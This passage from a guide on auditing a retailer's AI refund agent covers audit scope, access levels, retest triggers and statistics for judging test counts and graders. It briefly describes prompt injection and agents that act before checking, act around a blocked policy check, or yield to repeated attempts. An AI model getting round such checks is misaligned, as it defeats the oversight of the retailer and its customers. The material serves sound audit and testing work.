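The software around the model can matter too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored six models 60,112 times, both on their own and inside three kinds of software that organise a model's work. Two of the three changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Part of these shifts came from how the test measured sycophancy, because splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options. A buyer therefore can't tell in advance whether a change to the surrounding software is harmless.

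*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that customer-service agents with almost the same success rate on normal requests can differ greatly in how often direct attacks on them succeed, so good performance on ordinary tasks isn't enough to show that an agent resists attack.

For the same reasons, a safety report on the underlying model can't replace a test of the refund agent, and it can make the agent look safer or riskier than it is. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once it can use tools, and that strong controls can keep risk low even when the model itself is worrying. Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives an invented example of how a system's parts interact. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's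 recent messages about late nights, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The passing complaint ends in a formal report, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

Evidence about a supplier's management system is an even less direct guide to the agent's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board on 22 July 2026, argues that suppliers' certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body for cloud security, gives similar advice. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a company doesn't rely solely on its suppliers'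 audits and that the company's own configuration is assessed.

These documents are still useful for planning the audit. A model report can point to weaknesses that the auditor should test for, and a management certificate suggests that the supplier has some process for handling changes.

### A scope statement for the refund agent

The retailer's scope statement might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
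|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's dated version of 15 September 2026, with the settings in file 4 |
| Instructions | Version 31, saved on 2 November 2026 |
| Documents | Returns policy version 12 and 84 help pages, copied on 2 November 2026 |
| Tools and limits | Order lookup, read only; refund tool, up to $100 per order, to the original payment card only |
| Identities and permissions | One account used only by the agent, which can open only the logged-in customer's orders |
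| Filters | Reply filter version 7 |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Customer groups | US consumers with an account |
| Human approval points | A staff member decides every refund above $100 |
| Test environment | A copy of the live system with invented orders and no real payments |
| Not covered | Phone calls, guest orders, business customers |

The model line needs a dated version because a general name such as "latest" can point to a different model next month. The tools line should also record where each limit is enforced. The model might exceed a $100 refund limit that is written only in its instructions, but it can't if the payment system rejects larger refunds.

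The audit scope needs a separate line for languages because an agent may take different steps when the customer writes in another language. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, gave models the same tasks in up to 41 languages and compared the tools they chose. With random variation in the answers turned off, four models' steps matched across languages only 71–73 percent as well as they matched between two runs in the same language. The tasks were general, such as reading comprehension, and the tools were never run. A different sequence of steps isn't necessarily wrong, but the study gives the retailer good reason not to treat English results as evidence about Spanish.

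The environment line guards against an error that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which an auditor tests a trial configuration and assumes customers get the same one. On the day of the test, the retailer can export the settings of the tested system and the one customers use for the auditor to compare.

Suppose one auditor writes, "We tested the retailer's AI agent and found that it handles refunds safely." Another writes, "From 9 to 13 November 2026 we held 600 text conversations in English and Spanish with the system described in the attached scope statement. In 4 of them, the agent granted a refund that the returns policy forbids."

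In January the retailer raises the refund limit to $500 and starts serving customers in French. An insurer who reads the first sentence in February would think it still applied, and could not learn from it that the auditor never tested a $500 refund. If the agent wrongly pays out 100 times a month, the maximum monthly loss has risen from $10,000 to $50,000. The first sentence could also describe a test in which the refund tool was switched off and the agent only talked about refunds. The insurer can compare the second sentence with the current system and see what has changed.

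### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor with only chat access can talk to the agent as a customer would. This shows what the agent tells people and whether a persistent customer can talk it into promising a refund, but not what it does with its tools. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated flight-booking agent with 20 rules and trained another model to provoke violations. In one conversation, the customer left out the departure city. The agent politely asked for it, which looked correct, but the agent had already run a search without the city. The refund agent might similarly write "a colleague will review this" after it has sent the money.

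The auditing model saw only the chat, but the researchers graded the results using the full record of tool calls. The best trained auditors exposed violations of 11 of the 20 rules, while a fixed script exposed one. Chat can therefore work well for provoking failures, as long as someone checks the tool records afterwards. But it can't test every rule. The agent rarely got as far as making a booking, so the audits never tested the limit on passenger numbers. A retailer can reduce this problem by letting the auditor set up test orders that are one step away from a refund.

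Logs and tool records show which tools the agent used, in what order and with what result. They can reveal faults that a correct final result hides. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that got full marks for the outcome even though it skipped the check that its changes had gone through. But logs are only useful if they are complete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sent an email after a policy check had blocked its first attempt. Without the blocked attempt in the log, an auditor can't tell whether the agent acted properly or found a way around the check. In the retailer's case, a $100 refund looks ordinary unless the log also shows that the agent first tried to pay $140.

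AIUC recommends relying on such records rather than the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached its answer.

Access to configuration and code lets the auditor read the instructions, check where the $100 limit applies and test a filter separately from the model. This helps the auditor explain failures as well as find them. Neumann and Singh note that tests of a whole application can reveal a failure without showing which part caused it. The auditor still needs to run tests after reading the configuration, because nobody can reliably predict a model's answers from its instructions.

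Model internals are the numbers the model learned in training and the calculations it makes as it produces an answer. Auditors with access to them can search for rare failures more efficiently, or retrain the model to see whether it has hidden abilities, but they would learn nothing about the retailer's refund limit from this access.

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024). Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that a model accepts too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it from questions and answers alone. Chat-only tests also prevent auditors from studying the system's parts separately, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. The researchers wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals, documentation, code and the developer's own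 test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) defends chat-only access as the minimum for an informative audit. Its strongest point is that testing through chat shows how the system behaves, which documents can't do. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum access for an informative audit can still be too little for a particular purpose.

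The dispute about internals makes no practical difference to most retailers, because they can't give auditors that access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a company using someone else's model typically holds the logs, instructions, documents and tool records, but not the model's internals or training data. Their example is a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check whether someone tampered with a document or slipped instructions into a conversation, but only the model's supplier can check whether bad training data was the cause.

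A buyer commissioning an audit should offer the auditor access to the chat, complete logs and configuration, and direct questions about the model to the model's supplier. A retailer that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can also offer access to the model's internals, though it will probably learn more about refunds from the tool records. A buyer relying on an existing audit should ask what access the auditor had, because "no violations found" means much less if the auditor saw only the chat.

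### Changes that should trigger a new test

AIUC's submission lists changes that should make a company reassess an AI system. AIUC wrote the list for financial institutions and describes it as non-exhaustive, but it transfers easily to the refund agent:

| Change to | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, supplier or safety settings | The supplier retires the September version | Everything |
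| Instructions, policies, documents or filters | The returns window grows to 60 days | Deadlines, plus a general sample |
| Data sources or the mix of live data | Orders arrive from a newly bought brand | That brand's orders |
| Tools and connected systems | The agent can issue gift cards | Normal use and misuse of the new tool |
| Permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises to $500 | Refund decisions and attempts to exceed the limit |
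| Memory, autonomy or delegation | The agent remembers past conversations | Leaks between customers |
| Monitoring, logging or human oversight | An outside call centre takes over approvals | Handovers and approvals |
| Hosting or critical suppliers | A new company processes payments | Failed and duplicate refunds |
| Scale, geography, customers or use | The agent opens to Canadian customers | Canadian rules and French |
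| Threats, incidents or performance | Customers share a trick for getting refunds | The trick and variations on it |

Requiring a full audit after every change on the list would be unworkable. At $30,000 each, audits after weekly edits to the help pages would cost more than $1.5 million a year. AIUC therefore prefers a targeted reassessment when the company can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. That is easier to show for a new payment processor than for a new model, which can affect every answer. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when their conditions no longer hold, but acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should count. The buyer and the auditor have to set that threshold in the contract.

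### Contract clauses on notice and retesting

A vendor can't give more warning of a model's retirement than it gets from its own supplier. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Kim also searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models, and estimates that developers made 82 percent of them after the shutdown date. Only 4.5 percent of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Public code includes many abandoned projects, so commercial vendors may do better, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor will retest without being told to.

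The retailer needs notice from its platform vendor and retests from its auditor, so the following clauses belong in two contracts. The periods are starting points for negotiation.

1. "The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, tools, permissions or approval points, and five days' notice before changing instructions, documents or filters." A retailer that controls some of these itself should set the same rule for its own staff.
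2. "The vendor will forward its model supplier's notices within three working days." If the supplier gives 60 days and the vendor waits 30 before passing the news on, the retailer has lost half its time for testing and repairs.
3. "The vendor will report incidents and unplanned changes within two working days of discovering them." This can't cover a change that the vendor itself hasn't noticed, which only repeated testing of the live agent might reveal.
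4. "Before a change goes live, the auditor will repeat the tests for every affected line of the scope statement, several times each, and report the results case by case." An average can stay the same while individual cases break. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements in which running each test only once missed 42 percent of the items that had reliably changed.
5. "The auditor will repeat the full audit after a change of model, after the addition of any tool that can move money, and at least once a year." Agreeing the price in advance removes one reason to put the retest off.
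6. "The vendor will keep the previous configuration available until the new one passes." The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to look for such a way back. It won't help once the supplier has shut the old model down, so the retest has to finish before that date.
7. "If a change goes live without a retest, the report no longer applies to the affected lines, and staff will approve all refunds until the agent passes."

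Clause 7 is milder than the rule in *Recursive Governance* (2026), which would suspend an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new model version, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. Under that rule, a three-day retest would send about 10,000 of the retailer's conversations to human staff. Under clause 7, the agent could still answer questions about deadlines and deliveries, though it might get some wrong.

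A small retailer may have too little bargaining power to get all of this from a large platform. Clause 2 should be the easiest to win, since forwarding a notice takes the vendor almost no effort. Once notified, the retailer can pay for its own retest.

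## Judging the number and choice of tests

Sellers often advertise how many tests an agent has been through. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI agents had earned the AIUC-1 certificate after "more than 900 technical tests". Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, reports that the certificate's library contains more than 5,000 attack scenarios. A buyer can use either number to make a claim about the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the agent does something that would fail the test.

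### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the refund agent's true failure rate is p, and an auditor runs n tests, each an independent random draw from the agent's conversations. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If the auditor sees no failures, it can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a probability below 5 percent, so the highest rate the auditor can't rule out is the solution of

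(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence instead of 95, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 333 |
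| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are ceilings, and the true rate may be far lower, but seeing no failures doesn't mean the rate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared a small model with a version trained to write safer code. Neither version would typically fail in 2,000 runs, so that many runs couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

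The ceiling on the failure rate is higher for each type of risk, because only some of the tests cover it. AIUC-1 has six risk categories. KPMG doesn't say how it divided its tests among them, but an even split of 900 would put 150 in each category and give each a ceiling of 2 percent. Each ceiling has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the six is too low could reach 26 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all six at once, the auditor would have to raise each ceiling to just over 3 percent.

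If the auditor finds failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 9.2 for four. For example, 4 wrongly granted refunds in 600 conversations is an observed rate of 0.67 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent, or 1,500 conversations a month.

### Written scenarios and real customers

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, but the scenarios in a library such as AIUC-1's are not, even if their writers base them on real incidents. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The institute tested 22 models and found that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Even the wider population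 may be the wrong one for the retailer, because customers may not ask questions similar to an auditor's scenarios.

The share of hostile customers also affects the result, and *SCARCE (2026)* makes it an explicit input when estimating how often a model breaks its safety policy. Suppose the refund agent fails with 0.02 percent of honest customers and 5 percent of those who try to cheat it. If 1 percent of customers try to cheat it, the agent fails about 70 times a month, and if 10 percent do, it fails about 520 times, although the agent hasn't changed. An auditor who tests only attacks will therefore measure a higher failure rate than the retailer will see, and may still miss the mistakes the agent makes with honest customers.

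Such mistakes can cluster in a few unusual cases. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. The refund agent might similarly struggle with orders paid partly by gift card. If these make up 0.5 percent of conversations and the agent gets half of them wrong, it fails 250 times a month. Testing the agent on a library of 5,000 scenarios would never reveal this weakness if none of them involved a gift card. A random sample of 900 conversations would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one such failure.

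### Similar tests and repeated runs

Many scenarios in a large library are versions of one another. Mindgard explains that "5,000+ scenarios" describes coverage across types of attack, not 5,000 different techniques. One type is prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the agent processes. A tester can make several scenarios from the same instructions by putting them in a customer's message, hiding them in a document or translating them.

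If the 5,000 scenarios were 100 attacks in 50 wordings each, and the wordings of an attack always succeeded or failed together, the auditor would effectively have 100 tests, and the ceiling would be 3 percent instead of 0.06 percent. Real test sets fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average score. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

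A standard error 3.05 times as large is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. If the same were true of the 5,000 scenarios, they would count as roughly 540 independent ones, and the ceiling would be 0.56 percent. This is only an illustration, because Miller studied average scores rather than rare failures.

A seller can also reach a high count by running the same scenarios repeatedly. If an auditor runs n scenarios K times each, the variance of the average result (the square of its standard error) is

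(V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the chance of failure differs between scenarios, and W measures how much the result of one scenario varies between runs. Extra runs reduce only W/K. In Miller's worked example, running every question twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks understated the standard error by a factor of 2.93. If "900 tests" means 180 scenarios with five runs each, the ceiling after a clean result could be as high as 1.7 percent.

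Repeated runs are still worth paying for, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks. Over five runs, between 18 and 46 percent of the tasks changed between pass, partial and fail, depending on the configuration.

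*On Randomness in Agentic Evals (2026)* recommends running each task several times and using two additional measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, which suits a retailer that can't take back a reply. An agent that handles a certain request correctly 99 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of handling it correctly five times in a row, but only a 37 percent chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

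A cheating customer can also keep trying. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked 10,000 times. Retailers can limit this by blocking accounts that keep asking, so an auditor should test the blocking too.

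A fixed list of prompts, however long, can't imitate attackers who learn from the agent's replies. In the flight-booking study by Mishra and colleagues, a fixed script did much worse than trained auditing models. Customers who discover a trick may also share it, so a failure that was rare during the audit may become common a week later. The auditor should therefore spend some of the budget on testers who can change their approach, and report their findings separately. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens, so these findings show what is possible but give no failure rate.

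### Severity and the pass mark

KPMG's announcement lists some of the subjects tested, including hallucinations and prompt injection. It doesn't give the number of failures, their severity or the result needed to pass.

A published pass rate can mislead if it counts all failures equally. Suppose one refund agent passes 99 percent of its tests, and its failures are misstated delivery dates that each cost the retailer $2 in staff time. Another passes 99.8 percent, but its failures are $100 refunds it shouldn't have paid. If each agent handles 100,000 requests a month and fails as often as it did in testing, the first agent's errors cost $2,000 a month and the second's cost $20,000. The auditor and the buyer should sort possible failures by severity before testing and set a separate limit for each group.

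They should also fix the pass mark in advance, because a vendor that chooses it after seeing the results can always choose one that it has met. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95 percent sure that the agent wrongly grants refunds in fewer than 0.5 percent of conversations. Any of these rules would do:

| Independent tests | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes |
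|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 55% |
| 950 | 1 | 75% |
| 1,260 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,550 | 3 | 93% |

An agent with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass each of these tests only about 5 percent of the time. The larger tests protect the retailer no better than the smallest one, but a good agent is much more likely to pass them, so a vendor that is confident in its agent should want the larger test. The auditor also has to stick to the chosen row. If it starts with 600 tests, finds one failure and only then decides to run 350 more, the chance of passing an agent with a rate of 0.5 percent rises from 5 to almost 8 percent.

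### Retesting after a repair

Most audits of a new agent will probably find something to repair, and repeating the same tests after the repair can make the final result meaningless. Suppose the refund agent fails 9 of 900 tests. The vendor adds a sentence to the agent's instructions for each failure, the auditor repeats the same 900 tests, and the agent passes them all. The vendor then advertises 900 tests without a failure, but the rule of three no longer applies because the vendor fitted the agent to these cases. If the new sentences help only with the nine failed cases, the agent will still fail about 1 percent of new conversations, or 1,000 a month.

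Research on other systems suggests that this gap can be large. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench (2025)* examined 229 AI-written software repairs that had passed a set of generated tests and found that 50 of them failed hidden tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks (2025)* compared models that screen for harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91 percent of prompts from public collections but only 34 percent of newly written ones. Another model's accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points. The new prompts may also have been harder, but that wouldn't explain why the drop varied so much between models.

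A repair can also make an agent worse at other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 98 retail tasks before and after additional training. Its average success rate rose from 64.0 to 67.9 percent, but it did worse on 16 of the tasks. Some of the declines were due to chance, since only 10 of the changes in either direction were statistically significant.

The auditor should repeat the failed cases to check the repair, then draw a fresh sample in the same way as the first and calculate the failure rate from the new sample alone. The vendor must not see the new cases beforehand. NIST (2026) is building this precaution into a voluntary testing programme by keeping the test data from developers. A private auditor can do the same by holding back half of its cases until the vendor has finished the repairs.

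### Estimating very rare failures

Some failures, such as revealing a customer's address to a stranger, are so harmful that even one in 100,000 runs is too many. A retailer can't realistically measure such a low rate by ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about 10 million runs.

Researchers reduce this number by testing likely failures more often than they occur in practice and then correcting for the excess. In the gift-card example, 1,000 random conversations would include only two or three failures. The auditor could instead devote 500 tests to gift-card orders and find that the agent fails about 250 of them. Since these orders make up 0.5 percent of conversations, the estimated failure rate from this weakness is half of 0.5 percent, or 0.25 percent of all conversations. This estimate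 is precise, but it covers only a known weakness. If the other 500 tests found no failures, the failure rate in the rest of the agent's work could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

Kim and colleagues automated the search for weak spots and needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. Their method requires only the model's answers, so an outside auditor could use it, but they tested it on mathematics problems with known answers. It also found differences that ordinary scores don't show. Among models that were all more than 99.9 percent accurate, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others.

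Other methods require access to the model itself:

- Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. They could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its rate by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording says little about the next.
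- Reichherzer and colleagues estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded runs, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. They needed the model from before and after its safety training, with the probabilities it assigned to every possible next word or word fragment.
- Yang and colleagues estimated events as rare as one in a billion by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They worked with small models, and for events rarer than 1 in 10 million an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 16.

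Most retailers can't give an auditor this access. Even if they could, they would still need to know how often customers send similar prompts, because these methods only estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast risk at a much larger scale. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce dangerous information, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest to a larger number of prompts. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86 percent of cases. The increase is roughly the same as from KPMG's test count to the refund agent's monthly traffic. But an error of a factor of ten could mean 300 failures instead of a forecast 30, and the method assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that attackers don't adapt. The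 method may help a retailer decide where to test more, but it isn't precise enough for a pass mark.

### What a report should state about its sample

Official guidance is moving towards fuller reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors with every score, and claims that don't go beyond what the test covered. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves attack testing and agent evaluations out of scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents. A buyer therefore has to ask for the details, and a report should state at least these:

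1. The number of different scenarios, the number of groups of similar scenarios, and the number of runs of each.
2. Where the scenarios came from, what share the auditor drew at random from real conversations, and what share were attacks.
3. The number of failures at each level of severity, and any tests that crashed or that the auditor left out.
4. The highest failure rate that the results can't rule out, with the confidence level and the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that the grading caught every failure.
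5. The pass mark and the date on which the parties agreed it.
6. The results before any repair, and the results on new cases afterwards.
7. Whether the vendor had seen any of the cases before the test.

For the refund agent, the auditor could report most of this in one paragraph: "On 2 November we agreed to allow at most two wrongly granted refunds. We then replayed, once each, 1,260 customer requests drawn at random from October's conversations. The vendor had not seen the selection. The agent wrongly granted one refund, so we are 95 percent confident that it does so in fewer than 0.4 percent of such conversations. We also tried 60 attacks of 12 kinds, five times each, and one attack worked in two of its five runs. We give no failure rate for attacks because we do not know how often customers attempt them."

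## Judging the grading and the realism of the tests

When an auditor reports one wrongly granted refund in 1,260 conversations, that count includes only the failures the grading caught. If the pass mark allowed two failures and the grading missed two more, the agent actually had three and should have failed the audit. The result also depends on whether the test was realistic enough for the agent to behave as it would with customers.

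### Rules, human raters and judge models

A rule is a small program that checks a definite fact, such as whether the agent sent a refund of more than $100. Rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result on the same record, so they suit anything in the tool records. They work badly on free text, because an agent can misstate a deadline in too many ways to list.

A grading rule also needs a correct standard. If it takes the returns window from the same outdated page as the agent, it will pass the agent's wrong deadlines. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the example of the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The checks on Horizon treated its own output as correct, and its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents with AI systems and judged that 53 percent of them had set off no alarm.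 That is one researcher's reading of publicly known cases, so the true share could be quite different. The retailer can easily avoid an outdated standard by giving the auditor the returns policy directly, instead of the copy in the agent's document store.

Human raters can judge meaning and tone, but grading 10,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Raters also disagree, for example about whether "you should get your money back" is a promise. An auditor should have two people grade the same sample separately and report how often their verdicts differed.

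Large tests therefore often rely on a judge model, a language model that grades conversations according to instructions. It can grade 10,000 conversations overnight, but it makes mistakes of its own. A sensible setup for the refund agent uses rules to grade the payments, a judge model to grade the wording, and people to check a sample of both.

### How a judge model's errors distort the failure rate

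A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose the refund agent fails in 1 percent of conversations, and the judge model has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It grades 10,000 conversations:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
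| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.8 percent of answers as failures, almost three times the true rate of 1 percent. It rarely flags a good answer, but good answers outnumber failures 99 to 1, so about 71 percent of its flags are wrong.

This judge would mark 2 percent of even a perfect agent's conversations as failures, so no agent could meet a pass mark of 0.5 percent on the raw score. For a very bad agent, the judge would undercount failures, reporting about 25 percent if the true rate were 30 percent.

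Sellers may instead quote how often the judge agrees with human raters. Here the two agree on 97.8 percent of conversations, which sounds excellent, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 99 percent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each assigned its usual number of flags at random. In the example it is 96.3 percent, which gives a kappa of about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets 0, so a useless judge is easy to spot. But kappa combines missed failures and false flags in one number, so a buyer should also ask for sensitivity and specificity.

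A clean result is also weaker evidence if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches every failure, 900 tests without one can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.33 percent. That limit rises to 0.42 percent if the grader catches 80 percent of failures, and to 0.67 percent if it catches half.

### Correcting the result with human grades

If people grade a sample of the same conversations, the auditor can measure the judge's errors and remove their average effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that statisticians developed for imperfect medical tests. With failures as the thing to detect, it is

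true failure rate = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (sensitivity − false flag rate)

The false flag rate is 1 minus the specificity. For the refund agent, (2.78 − 2) / (80 − 2) gives 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1 percent.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true scores, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 with human grades. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few scores where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. An interval corrected for these errors contained it about 95 percent of the time. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals were reliable there too, but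 they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Such wide intervals are a serious problem when failures are rare. If people grade 200 good answers and 50 failures to measure the refund judge's errors, the 1 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, using Lee and colleagues' formula. With 2,000 good answers, the margin is still about 0.9 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false flag rate, because a small error in it is large compared with a 1 percent failure rate.

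The researchers also asked whether the same human effort would give a more precise answer without a judge model. On Chatbot Arena, human grading alone was more precise than human grading combined with any of the seven judges they tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close to making the combination better. On an easier set of questions, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve on human grading alone. Under their formula, a judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of slightly more than 99 percent to be worth using in this way on an agent that fails 1 percent of the time.

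When failures are rare, it works better for people to read all 278 flagged conversations, which removes the false flags, and a random 1,000 of the 9,722 that the judge passed. They would find the 80 failures that the judge caught and probably about two that it missed. At that rate, about 19 of all the passed conversations would be failures, and at most about 61 with 95 percent confidence. The agent's failure rate in the test would therefore be about 1 percent, and probably below 1.4 percent. Reading the 1,278 conversations takes about 64 hours and gives the retailer about 82 real failures to study, compared with about 13 in the same number of conversations chosen at random.

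The auditor has to remeasure the judge's error rates whenever the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using the same measured error rates for two models can make the worse one look better, and shows this happening on a set of exam questions. Suppose a repair cuts the refund agent's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but makes its replies longer, and the judge then wrongly flags 3 percent of good answers instead of 2 percent. An auditor who still assumes 2 percent would report a failure rate of 1.8 percent, and the retailer might undo a repair that worked.

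The correction also depends on whose conversations people graded. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce a judge's bias towards particular groups of answers, but acknowledges that the method may not help groups missing from the human-graded data and inherits the flaws of the human grades. If the sample contains no Spanish conversations, the retailer doesn't know how well the judge grades them.

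Grading can still be inaccurate with many judges. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judge models that assessed AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Taking the majority verdict left a worst-case error of 14.8 percent. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges rejected reduced that error to 2.8 percent, which suggests that most of the judges were too lenient. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human grading reduced it to 1.2 percent.

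The judges in these experiments graded chat answers, exam questions and programming feedback. Grading a refund conversation also means checking what the agent did with its tools, so an auditor can't assume a judge will be as accurate as it was in the experiments. The auditor has to measure its accuracy on the retailer's own conversations.

### Simulated customers and copies of tools

Auditors often use another language model to play the customer from a written description, such as "your kettle arrived broken and you have lost the receipt". Unlike a recorded customer, a simulated one can respond to whatever the agent says. But it may be unusually easy to serve, writing in complete sentences and giving the order number in its first message, while real customers send incomplete messages, change the subject or leave.

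A tester can also vary the language used in the tests. In a Singapore programme, a Thai banking group's technology company and the testing firm Vulcan tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. The retailer's customers may mix Spanish and English in the same way, but a simulated customer won't unless instructed to.

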